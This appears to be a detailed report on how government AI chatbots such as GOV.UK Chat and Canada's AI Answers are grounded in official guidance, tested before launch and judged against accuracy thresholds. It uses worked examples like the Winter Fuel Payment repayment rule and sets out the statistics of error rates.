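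A news story from last year may match a question about benefit rates better than the current rates page does, because it uses the same everyday words as the user. GOV.UK Chat ranks documents by type to try to prevent this. The Government Digital Service reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and worked with content specialists to give each type a weight in the ranking.

A citation should tell users when the rule took effect. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that legal tools with retrieval now tend to cite real documents that are out of date or incomplete, whereas older tools invented documents. The date when staff last edited a page doesn't solve this, because they may have corrected only a spelling mistake.

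An older rule can still apply after a new one takes effect. Suppose the appeal limit falls from 30 days to 21 for decisions made on or after 1 April. A woman with a decision letter dated 28 March still has 30 days, even if she asks on 5 April. If staff replace "30" with "21" on the official page, the assistant will give her the wrong deadline while citing an up-to-date source. The page should keep both rules, with their dates, until the last person under the old rule has passed their deadline.

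Dates also affect whether people trust a source. The Government of Canada's *Canada.ca blog* describes a usability study in which people ignored search results that seemed too old. A rule from 2012 may still be in force, so an assistant could show "in force since 2012, last checked in October 2026". Staff would have to do those checks, or the second date would be misleading.

Finally, the assistant can quote the sentence that sets the rule. Under "You have 30 days to appeal", it might show "You must appeal within 30 days of the date on your decision letter", with the heading and a link. Software can confirm that those exact words appear on the page, which is far more reliable than asking another language model whether the page supports the claim. A quotation would also have exposed the error in New York's answer about tips, because the only rule the chatbot could have quoted was about reporting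 them.

An accurate quotation can still mislead if it leaves out an exception in the next sentence. Lexis+ AI's answer about camping accurately described a law that appeared in the judgment but omitted that the court had struck the law down. Staff could mark sentences that belong together, so that the assistant never shows a deadline without its exceptions.

### When the guidance is faithful to the page but not to the law

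An assistant can cite the right page, quote it exactly and still be legally wrong, because the page may oversimplify the law. When an agency writes for the public, it may present disputed law as settled, treat its own reading as the only one, or leave out exceptions. Blank and Osofsky call this "simplexity".

Suppose the regulations for a disability payment allow 30 days to appeal but let the appeals office accept a late appeal from someone who was seriously ill. The agency's page reads "You must appeal within 30 days", with no mention of illness. A man comes out of hospital on day 40 and asks the assistant whether he can still appeal. It tells him the limit was 30 days, quotes the page and links to it. The answer's citation recall and precision are both 100%, but he gives up an appeal that the office might have accepted.

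A page that listed every exception would be hard to use, and most readers don't need them. But one extra sentence would often be enough, such as "The office can sometimes accept a late appeal, for example if you were ill."

The British team tests GOV.UK Chat's answers against the guidance, so an answer that repeats an oversimplified page would count towards the chatbot's 90% accuracy. To find such errors, someone who knows the law has to compare the page with the statute.

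### When to cite the statute as well

GOV.UK Chat doesn't use HMRC's staff manuals, which sit between GOV.UK's general guidance and tax law. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, concluded in *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026) that the tool may therefore be unsuitable for more complex questions.

There are good reasons to leave out the manuals, which are written for specialists. Including them would add many passages to the search that resemble a question but don't answer it. The search could then return a special rule for trusts instead of the simple rule most people need. The manuals also contain HMRC's view of the law, which a court may reject.

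But leaving them out removes many of the exceptions that make a simple answer wrong. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about fire-safety regulations, found that better retrieval of the relevant provisions substantially improved the answers. When the models had only some of the provisions, they often gave unsupported answers instead of declining to answer. A chatbot that has only general guidance may also lack provisions it needs whenever the answer depends on a detail.

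GOV.UK Chat could search the manuals only when someone asks how a rule applies to particular facts. It could then say that a special rule may apply and link to the relevant section, without trying to interpret it. Someone asking about giving a rented flat to her sister would at least learn that gifts have their own rules.

People need a link to the statute when they might lose a right or face a penalty, when the guidance uses words such as "usually", or when they want to challenge a decision. Most people looking for a form don't need one. The man leaving hospital may never read the regulations himself, but an adviser could use the reference to find the rule on late appeals in a few minutes.

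The language model shouldn't choose the provision. The Polish results show how often it might pick the wrong one, and Magesh and colleagues found that legal tools make mistakes about which authority outranks another. Westlaw's tool, for example, wrote that Nebraska's supreme court had reversed the U.S. Supreme Court on a question of federal law. Lawyers at the agency could instead attach the correct provision to each section of guidance, and the assistant could copy it into the answer. It should give the links to the guidance and the provision clear labels, such as "our explanation" and "the law itself".

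To attach those references, the lawyers would also have to compare each page with the law, and they would probably find some pages to correct. In Canada's third trial, every partner department found problems with its own web pages just by checking the assistant's answers.

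## How can grounding be tested before launch?

A team can test grounding by asking questions whose answers it already knows, then changing the facts, the wording or the source page to see whether the answer changes as it should. Reading plausible answers isn't enough, because a model can get a rule right from memory rather than from the source, and a reviewer can miss a wrong sentence at the top when a correct one appears further down.

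In May 2026, for example, LITRG asked GOV.UK Chat a question that began "My pension is £33,000" and continued "do I need to give you back my heating payment?" The Winter Fuel Payment helps older people in Britain with heating costs. HMRC takes it back from anyone whose total income is over £35,000, according to GOV.UK's page *Winter Fuel Payment*. Tax Adviser, a professional magazine, calls this a cliff edge because someone whose income is £1 over the limit loses the whole payment.

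Total income means one person's taxable income for the whole tax year. LITRG's *Winter fuel payment charge* gives the example of a couple, Lucy and Stan. Lucy has a State Pension of £12,000, a workplace pension of £24,000 and £600 of interest. Her total income is £36,600, so she has to repay her winter fuel payment. Another £200 of interest doesn't count because it comes from an ISA, a tax-free savings account. Stan has £14,500 and keeps his payment because a partner's income makes no difference.

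In the earlier pension example, GOV.UK Chat answered "No" and only then suggested checking the income threshold. The "No" is right if £33,000 is the person's entire income. But someone who writes "my pension" may mean only their workplace pension. If they also get a State Pension of £12,000, their total income is £45,000 and they have to repay.

### Seven ways the answer can fail

Answers that look equally wrong to the user can need quite different repairs.

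| Failure | How it could happen with this question | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Page not found | The search returns a page on who qualifies, but not the section on incomes over £35,000 | The search |
| Outdated page | The answer comes from a page written before the repayment rule existed | The source pages |
| Unsupported inference | The page excludes a partner's income, and the answer concludes that savings interest doesn't count either | The model or its instructions |
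| Missing condition | The answer compares the pension with £35,000 and never mentions other income | The model or its instructions |
| Misleading first sentence | The answer opens with "No" and brings in the income limit later | The order of the answer |
| Wrong link | The answer is right but links to a different heating benefit | The citation step |
| Unwarranted answer | The search finds no rule, and the assistant states one anyway | The rules for declining |

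LITRG's example is a misleading first sentence. LITRG worried that someone might read only that line and think they had a definitive answer.

Testers can't always identify the failure from the answer alone, so they also need to save the passages that the search returned. If those passages include the section on incomes over £35,000, the mistake happened in the writing. If they don't, better writing instructions won't help much. Search problems may be more common. *CIVI* (2026) tested ten models on questions about public services and traced 72.1% of their failures to retrieval rather than to gaps in what the models knew. To tell these failures apart, the Government Digital Service tests the parts of GOV.UK Chat separately. Its testing software, described in *govuk-chat-evaluation*, compares expected and actual output for one component at a time.

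### Building the question set

The public is the best source of ordinary questions. The Government of Canada's *Iterative design for AI help applications* reports that visitors leave up to 4,000 comments on Canada.ca every weekday, many of them questions. It advises teams to build test sets from these comments, after removing any in which software has masked personal information. Real comments contain the spelling mistakes, missing facts and wrong terms that officials tend to leave out when writing their own questions. The LITRG question is similarly imprecise, since "heating payment" is not the benefit's name and "give you back" implies that the chatbot is the tax office.

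People who leave comments have usually opened a web page first, so comments leave out those who went straight to the phone. Call-centre logs cover these callers. The logs are also a good source of follow-up questions, because advisers have to ask for the fact that changes the answer. The Canadian guidance recommends having call-centre staff rate early versions of an assistant, and those staff could also identify the questions callers most often get wrong.

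Subject-matter experts should then write hard cases, because a random sample of public questions may contain few exceptions. For the heating payment, a tax specialist might include someone with exactly £35,000, someone with a lot of ISA interest, and a couple who exceed the limit only when their incomes are added together. Britain used experts for its first pilot, for which content designers wrote ideal questions and answers, according to a team member's reply under the Government Digital Service's *Experimenting with how generative AI could help GOV.UK users* (2024).

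The set also needs questions that cannot be answered from the sources. Some should be obviously outside the assistant's remit. Questions that seem likely to be covered by an official page but aren't are more useful, because a model is more likely to guess the answers. Others should ask for a decision, such as whether HMRC will let someone off a repayment.

For each question, the team should record the page that contains the rule, the facts a good answer must include, any statement that would make it fail, and the date an expert last checked these details. Without that date, the test set will become outdated just as web pages do, and an assistant that correctly reports a new rule will fail.

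Part of the test set should stay hidden from the developers. If they see that the heating question fails, they can add an instruction about heating payments, and the score will rise without the assistant improving on other income limits. The Government Digital Service reduces this risk by ruling out fixes aimed at single questions. AI Answers is more exposed to it because it gives the model example answers that experts have approved. If a test question closely resembles one of those examples, a correct answer mostly shows that the model can copy the example.

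All versions of one question should go in the same part of the set, because a developer who has seen the £33,000 version has in effect seen the £32,000 one. Once developers have studied how the chatbot failed a hidden question, the team should move that question to the open part and write a new hidden one. The rarer the error the team wants to detect, the more questions it needs to hide.

### Eight versions of one question

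A single question shows whether the assistant can handle that question. Changing one thing at a time shows what the answer depends on.

| Version | What the tester does | Passing answer |
|---|---|---|
| All facts given | Adds "That's both my pensions. I also get £1,500 of taxable interest and nothing else." | No. Your total is £34,500, which is below £35,000. |
| Other income unknown | Asks LITRG's question unchanged | Only if your total income is over £35,000. Add your State Pension, other pensions and taxable interest. |
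| Source page removed | Deletes every page that contains the repayment rule | I couldn't find the rule on this. Contact HMRC. (The answer gives no income limit.) |
| Threshold altered | Changes £35,000 to £32,400 in a private test copy | Yes. Your pension alone is over the £32,400 limit. |
| False premise | Asks "My pension is £33,000 and my wife's is £9,000, so we're over the limit. How do I pay it back?" | Your wife's income doesn't count. You repay only if your own total is over £35,000. |
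| Reworded and repeated | Asks "get 33k pension do they want winter fuel money back" ten times, each in a new chat | The same condition and the same limit all ten times |
| Another language | Asks in Polish | The same condition and limit in Polish, or a clear message that the tool works only in English |
| Another tax year | Asks about a payment received in winter 2023 | No, whatever your income. The charge applies only from 6 April 2025. |

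HMRC's *Income Tax charge on Winter Fuel Payments* (2025) gives the start date in the last row. The answer should begin with a plain "No" in that version and in the one where the user has given all the facts. An assistant trained never to begin with "No" would therefore pass another version but fail these two.

The version with all the facts needs a matching version just over the limit. With £2,500 of interest instead of £1,500, the total is £35,500 and the answer becomes "Yes". An assistant that always says "No" to a pension of £33,000 would pass one version and fail the other. Asking about a total of exactly £35,000 would show whether the assistant treats that amount as within the limit.

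Testers should ask each question several times because one good answer may be luck, as it was when New York's chatbot first answered the housing voucher question. They should start a new chat each time, since the chatbot may otherwise just repeat its last answer.

Experts should settle disputes about which answers pass before the test. HMRC's *PAYE14020*, a page of its staff manual, exempts people from repayment if they received certain benefits, such as Universal Credit or Pension Credit, in a particular week. GOV.UK's section on incomes over £35,000 doesn't mention this exemption. Few people with a pension of £33,000 will be on those benefits, so it seems reasonable to pass an answer that leaves the exemption out. But if a user says she gets Universal Credit and has an income of £36,000, an answer that follows the GOV.UK section exactly would wrongly tell her to repay.

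### Removing the source page

The removal test shows whether an assistant will say when it has no source. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, has developed the clearest method. *Know Or Not* (Foo, Prasad and Khoo, 2025) applied it to 331 questions about immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving rules in Singapore.

1. A language model splits the official documents into single facts and writes a question and answer for each one.
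2. Software discards questions that are too similar, so that no remaining fact should answer another fact's question.
3. For each question, the researchers take away the fact that answers it and leave the rest.
4. The model under test receives the question with some or all of the remaining facts. The only correct response is to decline.
5. An automated grader records whether it declined. If it answered, the grader compares the answer with the missing fact.

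The right response is the same every time, so nobody has to write reference answers by hand. Foo and colleagues ran the test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, varying the instructions and the amount of text.

| Instruction to the model | Text supplied | Correctly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Cite a fact, or say there is no citation | None | 1.8% |
| Cite a fact, or say there is no citation | All remaining facts | 26.6% |
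| Cite a fact, or say there is no citation | The five closest facts | 40.2% |
| Use only the text, or say "I don't know" | All remaining facts | 49.2% |
| Use only the text, or say "I don't know" | The five closest facts | 60.7% |

A stricter instruction raised the share of correct refusals by about 20 percentage points. Supplying more text lowered it, perhaps because the model had more related facts to use in a wrong answer.

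Even with the best combination, GPT-4o answered about 130 questions it should have declined. About 43 of those answers were at least partly right, so it must have drawn on memory or made a lucky inference. The other 87 were mostly wrong. The share of questions it declined also varied widely by subject. With the same set-up, the model declined 84% of the driving questions but only 51% of the pension questions, so an agency should report this result by topic, not just as an average.

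Newer models have not solved the problem. GovTech's *Responsible AI Bench* ran the same 331 questions on dozens of models, most recently in June 2026. The average score was 58% and the highest was 70%. These scores come from a different mix of question types and search methods, so they don't show how much models have improved since GPT-4o.

An official assistant may do better than a bare model because it can have a separate check on whether the search found an answer, but its test may also be harder. Official websites repeat information, so a tester who removes one page from GOV.UK may also have to find and remove policy papers or news stories that give the £35,000 limit. The remaining pages will include some about the heating payment that don't mention repayment, and the assistant may conclude from them that nobody has to repay, much as New York's chatbot did with the rule on accepting cash.

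An assistant that declined every question would get a perfect score on the removal test. The tester should therefore ask each question twice, with the page and without it, and pass the assistant only if it answers the first time and declines the second.

### Changing the figure on the page

Testers can change a figure in a copy of the source page to see whether the assistant takes its answer from the page or from memory. If the copy gives a limit of £32,400 and the assistant still answers £35,000, the figure came from somewhere else. The test also shows whether the assistant will give the new figure when Parliament changes the limit.

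*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), a paper on a different way of giving documents to models, describes a careful version of this test. The researchers made two copies of a passage that differed in one invented fact and asked the same question about each. An agency could do the same by setting the limit at £32,400 in one copy and £38,700 in the other. A grounded assistant would answer "Yes" when given the first copy and "Only if your total income is over £38,700" when given the second. An assistant that ignored the page would give the same answer both times.

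The paper also used passages about invented people and places, after checking that the model couldn't answer the questions without the passages. An agency could copy this by adding a page about a made-up grant to its private test site. A correct answer about the grant could only have come from the page.

Recent models usually follow a document that contradicts their memory. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 trivia questions, such as who directed a film, and put a sentence with a false answer before each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When instructed to use only the document, as GOV.UK Chat is, all five models followed the false sentence almost every time.

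Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence less often when they had already given their own answer earlier in the conversation. They then followed it about 85% of the time, and only about 71% of the time for the best-known facts. An assistant could be in the same position if it stated an old limit from memory and then retrieved the page with the new one after a follow-up question. The tester should therefore run the altered-source test on follow-up questions as well as opening ones.

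Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, found more resistance to passages that contradict what a model has learned in training. When told to answer only from a passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage contradicted that knowledge in an implausible way than if it agreed. Some of the passages were absurd, such as one that attributed grooves on a moon of Mars to a dance party. The changed figure in a test should therefore be believable. If the test page set the income limit at £3, an assistant might reasonably reject it, and the failure would reveal little about how it handles a real change in the law.

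Both studies used general facts rather than legal rules, so an agency shouldn't assume their percentages apply to its own chatbot. The heating payment limit is also an easy case, because it dates only from 2025 and may not be in older models' training text. A limit that stood for ten years and then changed is a better test, since the old figure will appear many times in that text.

If the altered version fails, the tester should check the retrieved passages before concluding that the model answered from memory, because the search may have found a page that still had the old figure.

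### Scoring the claims

An answer can be partly grounded, so testers often score it claim by claim, much as the Open Data Institute did in its study of general chatbots. The score is the share of the answer's claims that the source text supports. GOV.UK Chat's developers have automated this scoring. *Add faithfulness metric* (chaecramb, 2025), a change to the tool's code, describes how a language model lists the facts in the retrieved text, lists the claims in the answer and compares the two.

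Suppose an answer to the heating question began as GOV.UK Chat's did and then made three more claims.

| Claim | Does the guidance support it? |
|---|---|
| You do not need to give back your winter fuel payment. | No, it depends on total income |
| HMRC takes the payment back if your total income is over £35,000. | Yes |
| You can check whether your income is over the threshold. | Yes |
| HMRC usually collects the money through your tax code. | Yes |

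The score is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. If the assistant added six more true sentences about tax codes, the score would rise to 9 ÷ 10, or 90%, but the user would still read "No" first. A better rule is to mark in advance the claims a person would act on, and to fail the whole answer if any of them lacks support.

The splitting can cause errors too. The sentence "If your total income is £35,000 or less, you do not need to give back the payment" is correct, but software that cuts it at the comma will produce the claim "you do not need to give back the payment". Each claim has to keep its conditions, because this one is unsupported without the income limit.

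The supported share also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out, so testers need a list of required facts as well. For the heating question with other income unknown, the list would contain the £35,000 limit and the point that all taxable income counts. If the search brought up an outdated page, an answer that repeated it faithfully would still score 100%. To catch that, testers have to compare the answer with a correct one that an expert has checked recently. DSIT lists groundedness, factual precision, factual recall and relevancy as separate measures for GOV.UK Chat. Separate scores are useful because high groundedness with low precision suggests a problem with the pages or the search.

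Checking whether each link supports the claim beside it is a related but separate job, with its own measures of citation recall and precision.

### Can software grade the answers?

Experts can't reread thousands of answers every time a developer changes the chatbot's instructions, so teams use automated graders for routine testing. These graders make only some kinds of judgement well.

Detecting a refusal is easy. In the test by Foo and colleagues, GPT-4.1 disagreed with the human label in only 4 of 338 cases. Judging whether an answer is good enough is harder, and there GPT-4.1 matched people in 86.4% of 206 cases. Judging whether a passage supports a sentence is harder still. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared GPT-4o's judgements of support with people's. Their judgements were identical 56% of the time when people worked from scratch, and 72% when people revised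 existing judgements. The higher figure may partly reflect people's tendency to accept existing judgements.

Most of the disagreements in that study concerned partial support. The "No" in the heating answer has only partial support, because the guidance supports it for some people with a £33,000 pension and not for others. Another person who reviewed the disputed cases sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge. Experts also make mistakes, especially when they skim, so an agency should have two of them grade the same sample separately, with a written rule for answers that are right only under some condition.

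A model that grades answers can also draw on what it learned in training, rather than judging only against the source passage. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's marks on 50 answers with people's, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Two people reached 0.90 with each other, but GPT-4o reached only 0.79 with people. In one case, the passage recommended treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil. The grader failed an answer that correctly reported this, because the advice was dangerous.

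This bias could invalidate the altered-source test. A grader that has learned the £35,000 limit may mark "£32,400" as wrong when it should pass. Ordinary software that searches the answer for the two figures is cheaper and more reliable for that test.

An answer's length can also distort its grade. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025) reports that good answers often got low marks, apparently because they were much longer or shorter than the reference answer.

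A grader that usually agrees with experts can still badly miscount the acceptable answers. In the Singapore test, GPT-4.1 agreed with experts on 86.4% of answers, in a sample where about three-quarters of the answers were unacceptable. It passed about a tenth of the unacceptable answers and failed about a quarter of the acceptable ones. If an assistant gave 90 acceptable answers out of 100, a grader with those error rates would pass only about 70.

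- Of the 90 right answers, the grader passes 75%, or 67.5.
- Of the 10 wrong answers, it passes 10%, or 1.
- The reported accuracy is 68.5%, although the true figure is 90%.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to correct for this. In words, the formula is:

true accuracy = (overall pass rate − pass rate on wrong answers) ÷ (pass rate on right answers − pass rate on wrong answers)

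Here that is (0.685 − 0.10) ÷ (0.75 − 0.10), which gives 0.90. To find the two pass rates, the agency needs a sample that both the experts and the software have graded. A good assistant produces few wrong answers, so the team may have to plant some, for instance by changing £35,000 to £53,000 in correct answers. It should also plant subtle errors, such as omitting a condition, because a grader that catches wrong numbers may miss omissions.

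*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against measuring a grader's error rates on one model and assuming that they hold for another. This matters whenever a team upgrades its assistant. If the new version writes longer answers and the grader marks down long answers, the new version may seem worse than the old one. The experts need to grade a fresh sample from each version before anyone compares them.

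### How the British and Canadian teams test

The Government Digital Service judges GOV.UK Chat on six criteria. With each change, it tries to improve at least one without making the others worse. The criteria would apply to the heating question roughly as follows.

| Criterion | What a tester would ask |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | Does the retrieved guidance support every statement, including the first? |
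| Relevance and answer rate | Does the answer deal with repayment, and does the tool handle questions outside its remit properly? |
| Factual accuracy | Does GOV.UK give the same limit? |
| Factual completeness | Does the answer explain that other income counts? |
| Reliability | Does the same question get the same answer tomorrow? |
| Reputational safety | Does the answer contain anything inappropriate? |

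These criteria cover most of the seven failures, but none measures how much a mistake could harm the user, and the last one is about harm to the government. A badly ordered answer could also pass, because an answer that opens with "No" and gives the limit in its third sentence contains all the required facts.

The team uses three kinds of evaluation. Automated tests compare the tool's output with prepared answers each time developers change something. Experts from the agency and other departments read real conversations and score them. HMRC's specialists were already scoring answers in 2024, according to the Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). Once the tool is in use, monitoring flags possible problems for a person to review. The graders in the published code include models from Amazon and OpenAI, while Anthropic's Claude writes the answers.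 This is sensible because another company's model is less likely to share Claude's mistakes.

In the web pilot, the Government Digital Service scored 419 whole conversations as well as single answers, and ran 99 remote usability tests with five timed tasks each. User tests are the best way to find out whether an answer's first sentence misleads people. The team could tell participants that they have a £33,000 workplace pension and a £12,000 State Pension, let them ask the chatbot about the heating payment in their own words, and then ask them whether they have to repay it. The share who wrongly answer no would measure the harm more directly than any score for the text.

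Canada relies more heavily on experts. In the third trial of AI Answers, staff from partner departments graded at least 25% of the questions about their own content, according to the Canada.ca Experience Office. By the fourth trial, FWD50 reports, experts from 15 departments were taking part. The team used its automated grader only for answers that resembled ones experts had already assessed. That is a sound way to save experts' time, as long as someone checks that the questions really are alike, because "my pension is £33,000" and "my income is £33,000" look almost identical but need different answers.

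If each department grades answers about its own rules, the graders will know the exceptions. But they may also share the department's blind spots, and could pass an answer that repeats an oversimplified page because they are used to explaining the rule that way. An outside adviser, such as someone from LITRG, would be more likely to object.

Most of the published Canadian results come from questions the public asked during trials, so people received the wrong answers before experts found them. The team also has a standard set of common questions, which it has used to test ChatGPT as well, according to the Canada School of Public Service recording. A set like that can expose errors before anyone relies on them. DSIT says GOV.UK Chat's test sets aren't public. Neither government appears to have published results from a removal test or an altered-source test, although both could run them on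 a private copy of their pages without risk to users.

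## How many test questions are enough, and what result justifies launch?

To show that fewer than one answer in 1,000 contains a critical error, a team needs about 3,000 randomly chosen questions and no critical errors in the answers. A few dozen questions can reveal that an assistant isn't ready, but they are too few to show that it is ready. American, Canadian, European and British rules on government AI set no accuracy figure for these assistants, so each agency has to choose its own and should do so before it sees the test results.

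### What a clean test shows

If an assistant gets a share p of all questions wrong, its chance of answering n random questions correctly in a row is (1 − p)^n. An assistant that is wrong 10% of the time would still answer 16 out of 16 correctly nearly one time in five, so that result is weak evidence that its error rate is below 10%.

The usual approach is to find the error rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

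(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is close to p = 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, a test with no errors would be too unlikely to explain by luck. The table uses the sizes of Alaska's two question lists and a much larger test.

| Random questions, no errors | The true error rate could still be | Errors per 100,000 questions at that rate |
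|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 17,000 |
| 91 | 3% | about 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The team can apply the same rule to critical errors alone. If 40 of the 3,000 answers omit a minor detail but none contains a critical error, the 0.1% limit still holds for critical errors.

If an assistant makes one critical error in 3,000 questions, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so the true rate could be as high as 0.16%. With two errors, the 3 becomes 6.3. Many good assistants would also fail a test that allows no errors. An assistant with a true rate of 0.02%, one-fifth of the target, would still make at least one critical error in 3,000 questions about 45% of the time. A team that can ask 6,300 questions could allow two errors and still show a rate below 0.1%.

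Passing the test is also weaker evidence if the team has made several attempts. A chatbot with a true error rate of 3.2% has a 5% chance of answering 91 random questions without an error. If the team tests up to ten equally bad versions, each on fresh questions, and launches the first to pass, it has about a 40% chance of launching one of them. The team should therefore publish its failed attempts along with the pass.

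### Why hand-picked questions don't give the same assurance

This arithmetic doesn't apply to Alaska's actual lists, because the court's team chose the questions and the formula assumes that every question the public might ask had a known chance of selection. A hand-picked list can make the assistant look worse than it is by including difficult questions, or better by including questions whose answers the developers have already fixed. Nobody can tell from the score which effect is larger.

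The questions also have to be independent. Ten wordings of a question about tips can expose weaknesses, but they test only one rule. Questions from the same conversation are also related. In Canada's second trial, people asked 2,866 questions in 1,983 sessions, according to the Canada.ca Experience Office. It would be safer to draw sessions at random than single questions, and to treat the sample as somewhat smaller than the number of answers.

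Grading 3,000 answers at five minutes each would take one expert 250 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. A small court may not receive that many probate questions in a year. It can still sample from the topics where mistakes do the most harm, such as deadlines. If it tested 300 random questions about deadlines and found no critical errors, it could show that the critical error rate for that topic is below 1%. That is weaker assurance than anyone would like, but it is much more informative than testing 300 questions spread across every topic.

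### How precise the published results are

If the auditors' six questions had been a random sample, Charlie's two correct answers would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 4% to 78%. The public AI tools got five right, which would be consistent with about 36% to 99.6%. These ranges overlap too much to tell which was more accurate, but the results were a good reason to run a larger test.

Canada's 96.7% for AI Answers came from 1,155 answers. The margin of error for a random sample is

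1.96 × √(0.967 × 0.033 ÷ 1,155)

which comes to about 0.01, or plus or minus 1 percentage point. GOV.UK Chat's 90% would have a margin of just under 2 points if it came from a random sample of about 1,100 answers.

Neither government has described its sample as random. Canada's partner departments may have chosen to grade questions that interested them. The people asking were also unusual. The Canada.ca Experience Office found that about 0.5% of visitors to unemployment insurance pages, and only 0.03% to 0.04% of visitors to health pages, clicked the invitation to try AI Answers. A full launch could attract people with different questions. The 1-point margin doesn't account for that possibility or for grading mistakes.

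### Why one average misleads

An agency needs separate results for each topic and language, and those have much wider margins of error. In the second Canadian trial, 309 questions concerned the tax agency. If experts graded 35% of them, the same share as in the whole trial, they graded about 108 answers. An accuracy of 95% on tax questions would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

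The third trial's accuracy was 96.9% in English and 96.1% in French. If 250 of the graded answers were in French, the French figure would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the gap could easily be chance. In the second trial, graders had only about four answers in each of the 22 other languages. Even if all four answers in a language were correct, the error rate in that language could be as high as 53%.

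Weighting errors by the harm they do can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Suppose experts assign 1 point of harm to a minor omission, 10 to an error that wastes someone's day, and 100 to a critical error, then grade 1,000 answers from each of two assistants.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 97% |
| Minor errors | 45 | 10 |
| Errors that waste time | 4 | 10 |
| Critical errors | 1 | 10 |
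| Total harm | 185 | 1,110 |

Assistant B has the higher accuracy but does six times as much harm. The weights are invented, and an agency would have to defend its own. The agency could start by asking whether a person can undo the damage. A missed appeal deadline is often final, while someone who pays too much tax may be able to claim the excess back.

Even a weighted error total can mislead, because a team could lower it by correcting 200 minor omissions while adding one critical error. The agency should therefore publish the number of critical errors separately.

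It should also turn the error rate into a number of people. The Canada Revenue Agency's staff answered just over 10 million calls in 2024–25. If a chatbot answered that many questions and 0.1% of its answers contained a critical error, 10,000 answers a year could cause someone to lose money or a right. If one in five of the people who got those answers acted on them without checking, that would be 2,000 people. A test on 3,000 random questions couldn't rule out this error rate, even if it found no critical errors.

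### What should an assistant have to beat?

An agency could require its assistant to answer correctly more often than its phone staff do. Many people would otherwise call, and in Canada's first trial 22% of those who left feedback said they no longer needed to phone or visit an office. An assistant that met this standard and was also available outside office hours would leave those people better off.

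Beating the phone line isn't enough to justify launch if the phone line is terrible. The Canada Revenue Agency's phone line scored 17% on general questions about individual tax. That result came from only 50 calls, so the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 8% to 30%, but even a chatbot that scored above 30% could be useless. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada measured the agency against the Taxpayer Bill of Rights, which promises complete, accurate, clear and timely information, and a chatbot could outperform the phone line without meeting that standard. AI experts quoted by CFJC Today (2025) thought it risky for the agency to turn to AI when its own staff struggled to give accurate answers. If the cause is unclear guidance, a chatbot that uses the same guidance may struggle as well.

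The search page is a more demanding comparison. It already exists, is free to use, and takes people to pages where they may notice an exception. DSIT reports that early users found GOV.UK Chat faster and easier than browsing GOV.UK, and comparable to its search. But speed and ease don't show whether people reached the right conclusion. In BIT's experiment, people with a chatbot did slightly worse than those with only the pages. To use this standard, an agency has to give people a realistic problem and check what they decide, which costs more than grading answers. The comparison also provides little information about people who can't find or understand the right page.

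Many people will ask a general chatbot if the government doesn't offer one. The Government Digital Service's launch announcement for GOV.UK Chat cited figures from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, showing that 54% of adults use AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier. An official assistant that is less accurate than a free chatbot does harm by attracting users, a point the MP Anthony Housefather put to the Auditor General about Charlie. But general chatbots change every few months, so an assistant could pass this comparison in March and fail it in June without changing. People also rely more on a government's answer, so an official assistant that is only as accurate as a general chatbot could still do more harm.

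The remaining option is an absolute ceiling on critical errors, regardless of how the alternatives perform. This directly addresses what users could lose. The woman who missed her appeal lost just as much even if the phone line would also have given her the wrong date. But any ceiling is partly arbitrary, and a very low one could keep a useful assistant from people who have nothing better. A team could also meet the ceiling by making the assistant decline almost every question.

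The ceiling on critical errors seems the best main test, as long as the agency also sets a minimum answer rate and checks that the assistant does no worse than the phone line and a current general chatbot on the same questions. Expected use can help the agency set the ceiling. If it expects to give 200,000 answers a year and decides that no more than 100 may contain a critical error, the ceiling is 0.05%. To show that the assistant meets it, the agency would have to test 6,000 random questions and find no critical errors. No published result shows an official assistant meeting that standard, since neither the British nor the Canadian team reports critical errors separately. If the assistant fails on some topics, the agency can leave them out and launch with the rest.

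### What the rules require before release

For US federal agencies, the main rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), or memorandum M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued it in April 2025. Inspectors were still applying it in September 2026. It doesn't cover cities or state courts, so it would not have applied to New York's chatbot or Alaska's.

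The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal or other significant effect on, for example, a person's rights or access to services. Before using such a system, an agency must test it, write an impact assessment and have someone outside the development team review that assessment. The agency must then monitor the system. The memorandum does not set a minimum accuracy or create any rights for the public.

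It is unclear whether an official assistant counts as high-impact. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes the "ability to apply for" critical federal services and benefits. If an assistant wrongly tells someone that her deadline has passed, she has in practice lost that ability. But the list covers AI that serves as a principal basis for an *agency* decision or action, and here the user makes the decision. An agency could argue that its assistant only explains the rules. The memorandum also excludes software that follows only rules written by people, which probably exempts the Interactive Tax Assistant.

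The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal staffing, interprets "principal basis" narrowly in hiring. According to OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, an AI output generally isn't a principal basis if an official independently reviews the data and reasoning before adopting it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a public chatbot, because no official checks the answer before someone acts on it.

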